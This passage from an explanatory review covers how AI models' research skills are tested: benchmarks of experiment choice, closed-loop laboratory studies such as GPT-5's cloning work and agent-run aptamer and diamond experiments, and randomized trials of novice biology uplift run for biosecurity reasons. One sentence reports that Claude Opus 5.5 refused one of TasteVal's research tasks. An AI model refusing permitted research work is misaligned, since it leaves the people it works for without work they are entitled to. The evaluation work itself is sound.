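which is about 59 criteria. The real number is three times as high, so the agents tend to fail in the same places.

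The models may share a weakness, perhaps because their training was similar, or some criteria may require details that nobody could work out from the records. Scores from biologists who attempted the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but the team's announcement includes none.

To test the second possibility, the team took five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task, pointing to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had. Astra then got all five right. In the drug-response task, the hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," and Astra's score on that task rose from 20 to 75 percent.

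Another hint concerned an enzyme that cuts DNA into pieces for sequencing. The records included charts of the piece lengths for different amounts of enzyme and reaction times. With 5 microlitres for two minutes, most pieces were around 210 base pairs long and few were long. With half as much enzyme for five minutes, the peak was at 238 base pairs, but many pieces were much longer, some over 1,000, a sign that the enzyme had left DNA uncut. The laboratory chose the first condition, but all five agents chose the second. After a hint to judge each chart by its whole distribution, Astra made the laboratory's choice, but its score for the task rose only from 35 to 40 percent.

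In the enzyme task, the agents made the wrong choice because they misread the chart. In the drug-response task, four agents understood what was missing and designed the right experiment, but gave it the wrong priority. LabBench's numbers for choosing the next experiment may therefore include some mistakes in reading results.

### How much the hints prove

The hints probably changed Astra's answers, even though the team ran each hinted task only once. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of getting each decision right without a hint, it would get all five right only about once in 240 tries.

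The team interprets the result as evidence that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it. That explanation fits the enzyme task reasonably well, but in the drug-response task the hint supplied the rule for ranking the experiments. A laboratory that mainly wanted to know whether the compound was safe, or whether the signal would appear again in other cells, might have ranked them differently. Without the hint, Astra may have had to guess which aim mattered most.

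The team also wrote the hints after it had seen the failures and the answers. A scientist who could write such a hint would already have done much of the work of choosing the next experiment. In a fairer test, someone who did not know the laboratory's decision would write the hints, and the team would run each task several times with the hint, without it, and with a general reminder to consider all the evidence. Adding hints to tasks that Astra had already got right would show whether they sometimes make its answers worse.

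Because each task was run only once, the scores also don't show whether an agent would make the same choice on a second run. That is the reliability question that matters most to a laboratory about to spend weeks acting on the agent's answer.

It is also unclear how often two good scientists would choose the same experiment. Anthropic ran into this problem when it built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. It estimates that human researchers agree with the labels 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a discussion of TASTE, a reader asked whether the researchers had agreed more than chance only after discussing and adjusting their judgements, and the reply was yes. If biologists disagree as much about the next experiment, many of them would also fail LabBench's criteria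 on choosing. Their scores for identifying a measurement would suffer less, because a measurement usually has only one correct description. Some of the gap between 47 and 21 percent could therefore come from the questions rather than the agents.

Some testers avoid treating a laboratory's decision as the correct one. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents a test of judgement in data analysis that uses artificial data with the right answers built in. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which has 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model receives the context of an experiment and a hypothesis, and it estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Grading the estimate requires only the experiment's actual result.

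The laboratory software company Benchling took the correct answers for its test from changes that scientists had made to published protocols to get them to work. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* reports scores of 59.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 47.1 percent for GPT 5.6. Each correct answer in such a test has worked at least once, but a different change might have worked too.

Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in its result. It offers to produce similar tasks at scale for partners, so it gains if models do badly and more data looks like the remedy. This does not make the numbers wrong, but the overall score of about 40 percent depends partly on the test's difficulty, which the team controlled by reworking any task that its trial solver passed trivially. The gap between identifying and choosing is better evidence than the overall score, although the reworking could have widened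 it too.

### Choosing with a score to follow

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found almost the opposite of what Gamow Labs found. They studied AI research, where an experiment is usually a training run. To test the choice of experiments separately from programming skill, they divided the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Human experts worked through the same Coder, which was blinded to whether a person or a model was directing it.

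The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe another that they did not use. The Researcher has to select 500 million tokens of web text, from a pool about ten times as large, to train a small language model that predicts text well in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment is to give every language an equal share of unfiltered text, as a baseline. The Coder builds the selection, trains the model and reports a score for each language. The Researcher can then test, say, whether removing menus and spam helps more than repeating the Zulu text. The experiments continue until the Researcher has used 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) or five days have passed.

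Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task, so on average the best attempt was the best of three. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model's run with the best expert's run through a ratio of computing time:

$$M=\frac{C_{expert}(s)}{C_{model}(s)}$$

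Here *s* is the final score of the lower-scoring run. For the better run, *C* is the number of GPU hours it needed to reach *s*. For the other run, *C* is the whole budget of 40 hours. If an expert's run ended at a score that the model had reached after 20 hours, *M* is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average *M* of 2.3 over six runs per task, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied widely between tasks, and a different choice of eight tasks could have given a quite different average. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but its average is still 2.25 if that task is left out for everybody. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

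The models' weakness in TasteVal was reading the results. A training run can turn out slightly better or worse by chance. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Although these observations concern Fable and not Opus 5.5, they contradict any general rule that models can interpret experiments but not choose them.

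Good choices did not require great originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 model submissions, and it classified none as containing a component new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent combined known methods, 8 percent changed a component, and none introduced a new one.

### Why the results differ

LabBench and TasteVal differ in nearly every condition that could affect the outcome:

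| | LabBench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Drug discovery and genomics | AI research |
| Attempts | One answer | Many experiments in sequence |
| Feedback | None | A score for each submission |
| Grading | Agreement with the laboratory's record | Measured result |
| Cost of a real trial | Often weeks, plus materials | GPU time at about $2.50 an hour |
| Human comparison | The laboratory's own decision | Best expert on each task |

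**Feedback** makes it easier to recover from wrong choices. Suppose one idea in five improves a result. An agent with one attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time, but an agent with ten attempts and a dependable score has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one improvement. The experts in TasteVal also had feedback, so it can't by itself explain why Opus 5.5 beat them. But it may suit models especially well, because they can run many experiments without getting tired or bored.

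Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect by hiding the score in four tasks. The agents could still run experiments, but they had to work out how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, its ratio would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1, so it would lose its lead but still be level with those experts, which would not make it a poor chooser of experiments. LabBench is stricter because its agents never see the results of anything they propose.

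The grading matters because TasteVal gives full credit to any experiment that works, while LabBench can mark an unusual one down for differing from the laboratory's. TASTE partly supports this explanation. Like TasteVal, it concerns AI research, but it grades models on whether they agree with human preferences, and they did worse than human researchers. As the same reader pointed out, the comparison is flawed because only the researchers could discuss their judgements before settling on them. TASTE also gives no feedback, so it can't separate the effect of grading from that of feedback.

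The TASTE results are also a reason to doubt that the field of research explains everything. Models may well know more about training language models than about cell biology, where much of the practical knowledge is never published, but they still did not do well on TASTE, which concerns AI research. Reilly and colleagues think that the agents know enough biology but have difficulty committing to one experiment.

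The **cost of a trial** is harder to separate from feedback, because expensive experiments are usually also few and slow. The whole computing budget for a TasteVal run is about $100, so a wasted experiment hardly matters. In a wet lab, cells can take weeks to grow and respond. Ding and Feng's simulated greenhouses combine TasteVal's kind of grading with slow trials. After their low-cost models fell behind the optimisation program, Ding and Feng had other methods re-analyse the evidence from a year of experiments, but the new recommendations were not significantly better. The models' main weakness was therefore probably where they started and which experiments they tried, not how they read the results, though stronger models might not have the same trouble.

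An agent can save resources by predicting how some experiments would turn out instead of running them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked them to predict the scores. They measured the errors relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change gives an average error of 0.608, and random variation in training makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models' errors are roughly halfway between these two values. These models can rule out some bad ideas in advance, but they would still need to run most of the experiments whose results matter.

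Repeating TasteVal with a limit of one or two experiments would be a simple way to separate choosing well from trying often. If Opus 5.5 then fell behind the experts, its lead in the original test would be mainly due to running many experiments. For LabBench, biologists could answer the same 20 tasks from the same records, and a laboratory could run some of the experiments that the agents preferred to the recorded ones.

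## Testing a model's proposals by running them in a real laboratory

When a laboratory runs the experiments a model proposes, graders can judge the proposals by their results. But each proposal takes materials and days of work to test, so few are tried. A good result can also have causes unrelated to the model.

### The loop and its controls

In a closed loop, testers give the model a goal, a starting method and a measurement that defines success. The model then proposes changes in batches, using the results of each batch to plan the next, until the rounds or the money run out. The loop tests the model only if the model makes the choices. In AILA's calibration run, a genetic algorithm made them instead.

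Suppose the goal is a smoother surface, and the current polishing recipe leaves a roughness of 1.73 nanometres. The model proposes eight new recipes, and the best one measures 1.4. Before anyone credits the model, the test needs four controls:

- **An unchanged baseline in every round.** A worn microscope tip can't reach into narrow pits, so it records a smoother surface than a sharp one. If a sample polished with the old recipe on the same day also measures 1.4, the improvement came from the tip.
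- **Replicates.** Someone who picks the best of eight single measurements will tend to pick a lucky one. Repeating the winning recipe several times shows how much of its lead was luck.
- **A comparison proposer.** An expert, a random search or a standard optimisation program gets the same number of attempts.
- **A check on fresh samples.** The recipe may suit only the piece of material on which the model developed it.

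A new recipe can pass the baseline, replicate and fresh-sample checks even if finding it took no skill. Assessing the model's skill requires comparing its results with those of the comparison proposer.

### GPT-5 and a cloning reaction

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the study with Red Queen Bio. The study used a routine form of molecular cloning, in which biologists join a gene to a ring of DNA, put the ring into bacteria and count the colonies that carry it. GPT-5 had to improve the method to get more correct colonies from the same amount of DNA.

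GPT-5 worked on two steps. For joining the DNA, it proposed 44 reactions over five rounds, with eight to ten in most rounds. Scientists ran each round's reactions and gave it the best results before the next round. For getting the DNA into the bacteria, it made 13 proposals in a single round, with no feedback. The prompts followed a fixed form, to which people added only clarifying questions.

The final method produced 79 times as many correct colonies as the baseline. Very little of that gain came from the closed loop, which after five rounds had produced a joining reaction 2.6 times as good as the standard one. The best of the 13 one-round proposals gave a 36-fold gain on its own. The 79-fold gain is therefore mostly evidence that GPT-5 made one very good suggestion at the first attempt, while the evidence that it can learn from results is the 2.6-fold gain.

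In the screening rounds, the scientists measured each reaction once. If all 44 reactions had really been equal to the baseline, and single measurements varied around it with a standard deviation *σ*, the best of them would on average have exceeded the baseline by

$$E[\max(x_1,\dots,x_{44})]\approx 2.2\,\sigma$$

With a *σ* of 30 percent, a useless change would look 66 percent better. A closed loop makes this worse, because the lucky reaction also influences what the model proposes next. OpenAI saw signs of this when the scientists retested the top eight reactions. Many showed smaller effects than before, and one family varied so much that a single lucky result could carry it into later rounds. The strongest reaction that held up came from the fifth round.

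The study had an unchanged baseline, and the final figures come from three independent repeats. But the repeats used the same gene and the same DNA ring as the screening, so they only partly count as fresh samples. OpenAI also describes the gains as specific to its set-up. The new joining reaction adds two proteins. In an ablation, the reaction with only one of them did worse than the baseline, which is good evidence that the pair causes the gain.

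OpenAI reports no comparison in which an experienced biologist or a random search got the same 57 attempts. This gap is especially serious for the 36-fold gain, because that gain came from a simple change in handling the bacteria, and other researchers had already published a similar idea.

A side experiment with a robot shows why the baseline is needed. The robot and the scientists each ran both the standard reaction and GPT-5's best reaction from the first round. The new reaction was 2.39 times as good as the standard one when the scientists ran it and 2.13 times as good when the robot did. But the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies overall. Without its own baseline, the robot's run of the new reaction would have looked about 80 percent worse than the scientists' run of the standard one.

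### A running copy of the robot's bench

A robot needs exact movements, and a proposal can fail when the model's text is converted into them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, Google's software for this step. VERID keeps a continuously updated digital copy of the robot's bench, including the position of every plate, the liquid in every well and the number of pipette tips left. An agent can query it to find out, for example, how much liquid remains in a given well.

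The agent sends its commands in blocks. Before the robot runs a block, VERID makes a digital copy of the bench in its current state and runs the block on the copy. It rejects a block that would draw from an empty well, pipette into a plate with its lid on or push the tips into the side of a container. During the real run, it records the state of the bench, the commands and video. The digital copy is kept if the system breaks down, so when communication failed while the robot was measuring the last of four dyes, the agent continued from that point without repeating the other three.

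All the tests used dyed water, with an early version of Gemini 4 Argon as the agent. Dye is cheap, and a plate reader shows immediately whether the robot delivered the right amount, but these tests can't show how an agent copes with living cells.

In one test, the agent tried to lower eight tips into a trough at once, but VERID blocked the move because the tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead and later took samples with all eight. The eighth tip then seemed to deliver about 28 percent too little. To find out why, the agent repeated the procedure with a different tip left out of the mixing, and the shortfall moved to that tip. The tip left out had been delivering the right amount, while the other seven delivered about 41 percent too much because mixing had coated their insides with dye. VERID had prevented a collision,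 but the agent's workaround caused an error that the simulation could not predict, because it tracks volumes and not films of liquid on plastic.

A human operator found the cause of another error. The agent had to dilute four dyes by half, eleven times in a row. For three of them, each step diluted the dye by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. At 1.45 per step, eleven steps give a 60-fold dilution instead of a 2,048-fold one. The agent suspected poor mixing. The operator watched the video and saw that the tips were touching the bottom of the wells, where they picked up the densest dye and sometimes got blocked. After the agent raised the tips and changed the mixing, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

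In the last test, agents had to work out the composition of unknown dye mixtures from camera images. The score measures error, so zero is perfect. One agent's score worsened from 247 to 307 over four rounds of experiments because the extra dye it added overloaded the camera. The next agent received its notes on what to avoid and scored 58 on new mixtures. Delley and colleagues credit the notes with the improvement. The notes may have helped, but another agent had scored 85 without any, so differences between runs or sets of mixtures could explain much of the improvement.

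### The myoglobin screen

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced two separate experiments, VERID and a search for new aptamers, which are short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a particular protein. In the aptamer search, agents designed the strands and analysed the results, and people did the bench work.

Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, ran three main rounds, each with roughly 640 to 1,450 DNA strands. In each round, they attached a protein to magnetic beads, added the mixture of strands, washed the beads and sequenced the DNA that remained. If a strand is more common after this process than before, it has probably stuck to something. The two target proteins were thrombin, for which good aptamers already exist, and myoglobin, a muscle protein with no natural place for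 DNA to bind.

In the second round, the share of strands that became at least twice as common on the myoglobin beads rose from 6.5 to 12.4 percent. The researchers also put the same mixture on beads without protein and on beads with other proteins. But after correction for the bare beads, 3.7 percent of the new myoglobin designs counted as hits, down from 10.2 percent in the first round.

In the comparison across proteins, 89 strands bound to myoglobin, but the agents had designed 72 of those for other proteins. A strand designed for another protein was more likely to bind to myoglobin (13.9 percent) than a strand designed for myoglobin (9.3 percent). Nearly all of the unwanted binders had the same compact fold, the G-quadruplex, which is common among published aptamers and sticks to many surfaces. An agent that saw only the results from the myoglobin beads would have had good reason to propose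 more strands with this fold.

According to Cutts and colleagues, an agent worked this out from the sequencing counts without human hints. For the third round, the agents switched 72 percent of the myoglobin designs to other shapes, and the hit rate rose to 33.5 percent. The team also included 53 random strands as a control, and none was a hit. With so few random strands, their true hit rate could still be as high as 5.5 percent, so random DNA might match the second round's 3.7 percent but clearly not the third round's rate.

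The paper also reports that specificity recovered from 19.1 to 72.4 percent, which somewhat overstates the agents' improvement. The 19.1 percent is the share of myoglobin binders that the agents had designed for myoglobin, 17 out of 89. That share depends partly on how many of the strands were myoglobin designs. These made up about a quarter of the strands compared in the second round and about half of the new designs for the three proteins in the third, so the percentage would have risen even if the designs had not improved.

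A second operator repeated the third-round screen with the same mixture, and the two operators' initial calls on whether each strand bound to myoglobin agreed for 90 percent of strands. This rules out a fluke in a single run. To check that individual strands bind outside the mixture, the team tested eight thrombin strands separately. Six bound, and the four strongest were modified versions of known aptamers. The team did not test any myoglobin strands this way.

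Like the cloning study, this one did not compare the model with another proposer. Cutts and colleagues acknowledge that they would need two comparison groups, one of designs made without feedback and another of designs made without a reasoning model. The harness also changed after the first round. Google's general-purpose AI co-scientist designed that round, and a system built for aptamers designed the other two. For thrombin, the hit rate rose from 0 to 26 to 42 percent, and the first increase may be due as much to the new system, which could simulate how whole strands fold, as to the laboratory results.

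To see whether a prediction program could have replaced the laboratory, the team tried twelve scores from such programs on the third-round myoglobin strands. Boltz-2, which predicts how a strand and a protein fit together, ranked a hit above a miss 49.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A simple calculation of how cleanly a strand folds reached 76 percent, but it uses no information about the protein.

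### Several models and one diamond

In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) let agents choose the research question as well as the experiments. The apparatus measures defects in a diamond. Each defect is a nitrogen atom next to a missing carbon atom, and its spin makes it behave like a tiny magnet. Microwave pulses turn the spins, and the diamond's brightness under a laser shows how far they have turned.

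The team gave different models different jobs:

| Role | Model | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | GPT-5.6 | Suggest research questions |
| Principal investigator | GPT-6 Pro | Choose the question, develop the theory, judge the evidence |
| Computational researcher | GPT-6 Astra | Check the theory on a supercomputer |
| Experimentalist | Claude Fable 5 | Write the control software and take measurements |
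| Manager | Claude Opus 5 | Pass documents between agents and help plan |

The system also had reviewers and a safety agent that had to approve each experiment. Over about 30 hours, the principal investigator rejected 75 proposals, mostly because they were already known, wrong, trivial or untestable. The proposers kept returning to the same ideas, so the manager added those ideas to an exclusion list. The question that finally passed was a revised version of a rejected one.

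It concerns calibration. The spins in a diamond all respond slightly differently to a pulse, and nobody knows exactly how. How many pulse sequences must a physicist measure before predicting the response to all the others? The proposal showed that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 would be enough for sequences of up to *L* pulses. The principal investigator proved that the smallest sufficient number is

$$d_L=L^2+1$$

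For sequences of up to three pulses, this reduces the number of measurements from 91 to 10. The proof assumes that the pulses differ only in phase (the timing of the microwave's oscillation) and that each spin's errors stay the same throughout a sequence.

To test the result, the agents measured ten sequences and predicted four others. The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation could have predicted the same four values, so a correct prediction would have proved nothing about the theory. In the revised design, the theory and two interpolation rules gave different answers for a combination of the four signals *T*:

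$$S=\frac{-T_1+T_2+T_3-T_4}{4}$$

The interpolation rules predict zero. The agents fixed the criteria for success before taking data, and fixed the numerical predictions before calculating any of the four target values.

The first run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should have left the signal unchanged, but the signal changed. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6 percent over the morning and jumped by another 2.9 percent at 11:48, when someone switched on the lights. Because the apparatus alternated between two sets of measurements every ten minutes, each set had recorded a different part of the drift.

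The principal investigator called the run inconclusive. The agents reordered the measurements so that the two versions of each sequence ran close together, and tested the new order in short pilot runs. A new six-hour run passed the controls and the accuracy criteria. The theory predicted that *S* would be 39.7 ± 1.3 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, and the measured value was 40.0 ± 0.4.

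The agents repeated the experiment because a control had failed. The first run had already given the answer they wanted, so this was not a case of repeating an experiment until it works, which is a well-known way to get false results. A bigger weakness is that the rival rules used only five of the ten calibration measurements. The result therefore shows that the other five carry useful information, but not that the theory predicts better than an experienced physicist would. The experiment also covers only four targets on one diamond. For longer sequences, the evidence for the law comes from the proof and the computational researcher's checks.

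### What people supplied

| | Cloning | VERID dye tests | Aptamers | Diamond spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | People | People | People | Agents, within a written brief |
| Next experiment | GPT-5 | Agent, with an operator's help in two of three tests | Agents | Agents |
| Bench work | Scientists | Robot | Researchers | Apparatus under an agent's control |
| Reading the results | Scientists counted colonies, GPT-5 interpreted the counts | Agent, with an operator finding one cause | Agents, from counts that people prepared | Agents |
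| Prepared beforehand | Starting method and prompts | Robot, dyes and VERID | Screening method and design software | Apparatus, agents' roles and safety limits |

People did the least work in the diamond experiment, partly because software can run every measurement once the diamond is in place, and nobody has to mix anything. In biology, OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks comes closest to needing so little human work. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, people mainly prepared reagents and supplies and loaded and unloaded the machines.

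The preparation people do is easy to overlook in such a comparison. Mansouri and colleagues' agents worked for days without scientific instructions, but people had created the role of principal investigator, given it the power to reject anything, and told it what to look for. An agent refused to accept the first run because it was following a rule that any failed control makes a result inconclusive. The agents wrote that rule themselves for this experiment, but people had designed the system to make them criticise each other.

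### One success is not a success rate

OpenAI's three repeats show that the improved cloning method works repeatedly, but not how often GPT-5 would find such a method. That rate has to be measured across campaigns, each being the whole series of rounds from the first prompt to the final result, and OpenAI ran only one. At 95 percent confidence, a single success is compatible with any true success rate above 5 percent. The 44 reactions don't narrow this range, because they all belong to the same campaign and each round built on the one before.

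Successful campaigns are also more likely to be published. Mansouri and colleagues mention earlier projects, whose ideas their proposers had to avoid, but report on only one investigation. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

A test with many separate goals gives a success rate. In *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026), Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 16 targets, and two outside companies made and measured them. One target gave no usable measurement. The models found at least one working design for 14 of the other 15, or 93 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 68 to almost 100). Of the 1,320 individual designs, 354 worked, or 27 percent. Both rates apply only to targets similar to these, most of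 which came from an existing benchmark.

A laboratory could do something similar for cloning. A round takes one or two days, so the laboratory could start ten copies of the model from the same prompt, keep their results separate and run all ten campaigns in parallel, alongside ten random-search campaigns. That would take several hundred reactions, most of them done by hand if no robot were available.

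### When the laboratory fails

Some failures come from physical problems in the laboratory rather than the model's reasoning. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, the robots stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. Sisson reports that the system then alerts a graduate student, who can use the laboratory's cameras to try to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

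In a closed loop, silent faults are more dangerous than obvious ones such as a jammed rack, which reduces the laboratory's autonomy but is easy to notice. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the silent faults. If a robot fails to add an ingredient, the model receives a bad result for what may have been a good idea and will probably abandon it.

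Cameras can catch some of these faults. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes a webcam system that takes about two seconds to check whether the right equipment is in the right place before a pipetting robot starts. It cannot measure volumes or detect a single missing tip, and it does not monitor the run.

If the unchanged baseline and the new proposal both do badly on the same day, the fault is probably in the equipment or the materials. If only the proposal does badly, a person can repeat it by hand to check whether the robot caused the failure. In the cloning study, the robot's results showed nearly the same improvement as the scientists' but with a tenth as many colonies, so this check would have supported using the robot to compare reactions but not to measure yield.

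Blame is harder to assign when the robot does exactly what the agent asked. In VERID's dilution test, small differences in height between the robot's channels left some tips pressed flat against the bottom of the wells. That is a hardware problem, but the agent had accepted the default setting that put the tips there, and it then attributed the failure to mixing alone. A score for that run would have counted the hardware problem, the choice of setting and the agent's diagnosis as one failure.

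## Randomized trials of people working with a model at the bench

The scientists in OpenAI's cloning study only carried out GPT-5's instructions, so the results mainly reflected those instructions. When a model instead advises a person at the bench, the person decides what to ask, which answers to believe and how to act on them. A beginner who succeeds with a model's advice might have done just as well with a search engine.

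### Uplift and how to state it

To measure uplift, testers randomly assign people to work with or without a model. If participants could choose, the most motivated or those struggling most might pick the model, and testers couldn't separate the model's effect from the effect of those differences. The comparison group can still use the internet, as people without a model would.

There are several ways to state the uplift. Suppose 50 percent of people succeed without a model and 80 percent with one. The uplift is 30 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.6, or an odds ratio of 4. The odds ratio compares the odds of success (successes per failure) with a model, where the success rate is *p₁*, to the odds without one, where it is *p₀*:

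$$OR=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

When a model helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the plain ratio, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support. In the largest trial at the bench, the estimated effect of using a model on the main outcome was slightly negative.

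### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues at the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran it for biosecurity reasons, because researchers and governments want to know whether models give untrained people laboratory skills that they could misuse. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five basic molecular biology tasks using low-risk materials. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

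Seventy-six participants had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the safety filters that block some biology questions. Everyone took a four-hour course in using models before the random assignment. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no protocol and no teacher. They could try each task as often as they liked. The internet group's computers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could message anyone for help.

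The team publicly registered the main outcome before the participants started, so it could not pick the most flattering result afterwards. An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to the two groups. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples, so the scientists who measured them did not know who had used a model. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the team counted them as not finishing. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison if, for example, frustrated people had left one group more often than the other.

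| Completed | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The percentages for the main outcome represent very few people, five of 76 without models and four of 77 with them. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the model group would occur about three times in four. The value is so high because the team tested only for a benefit, and the model group did slightly worse.

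### What nine successes can rule out

The team had planned for a much larger effect, expecting from its pilot work that 18.8 percent of people would finish without models and 40.4 percent with them. About 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial lost much of its ability to detect a difference.

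How large would the true effect have to be for a trial of this size to detect it reliably? For a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level, with an 80 percent chance of detection and *n* people per group, the answer is approximately

$$p_1-p_0\approx(1.645+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect. With *p₀* at 6.6 percent and *n* at 76, *p₁* is about 20 percent. The team used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts but is stricter, and this raises *p₁* to about 22 percent. For the trial to be likely to detect an effect, models would have had to more than triple the share of people who finished.

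The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The team estimates that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, so that about 12 percent finished, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group succeeded, and the model group would have needed 13 successes for a significant result.

After a trial, the confidence interval is a better guide than the chance of detection. The share of people who finished was 1.4 percentage points lower with a model than without one, with a 95 percent interval from −9.9 to 6.9. At the upper end, about 13.5 percent of people would finish with a model, roughly twice the rate without one. The trial is therefore good evidence against the jump of more than 20 points that the team had planned for, but it can't exclude a doubling. Reliably detecting a doubling would take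 about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as took part.

This problem was worse in an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried a basic molecular-biology task, some with only the internet and some also with OpenAI's o1 model. The group with the model tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With five people in each group, even three successes against none would not be significant. A pilot of this size can help researchers find out whether the tasks and instructions work, but it is of little use for measuring uplift.

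### Help along the way

The model group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where it succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in cell culture success rates was not quite significant (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was significant, with 80 percent succeeding with models and 62.5 percent without (P = 0.025). But the team did not correct for testing five tasks separately. Five independent tests of a useless aid would show at least one significant benefit 23 percent of the time, so the cell culture result is promising but needs repeating.

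Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the model group than in the other group. The steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. An analysis that takes this order into account gives a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. This is fairly good evidence that the models helped beginners to get started.

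Pooling all five tasks, the team estimates that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

Differences between people mattered at least as much as the model. Active Site's summary explains the low completion rate by multiplying the success rates of the core tasks, which assumes that success at one task is unrelated to success at another. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start the third core task, so only the success rates for cloning and the third task need multiplying. This would predict about two finishers per group, but five people finished in one group and four in the other, so the same people tended to succeed at both tasks.

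Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning also suggest that a small trial could easily give a misleading result if a few more of the able people happened to land in one group. In cell culture, people who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.9 times the odds of success, while people with a model had about 1.8 times the odds of those without one. Both figures are uncertain, and the participants took the reasoning test only at the end of the trial.

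### Novices at a computer

A computer-only study published in the same month found a large benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with or without models of the same generation as Active Site's. The novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report in their summary that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95 percent interval: 2.63 to 6.87).

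The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so some of that lead may be due to the extra time. Much of the evidence comes from just ten participants without a science background, who answered the questions in six of the benchmarks, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 participants, who could program, typically did one long task each.

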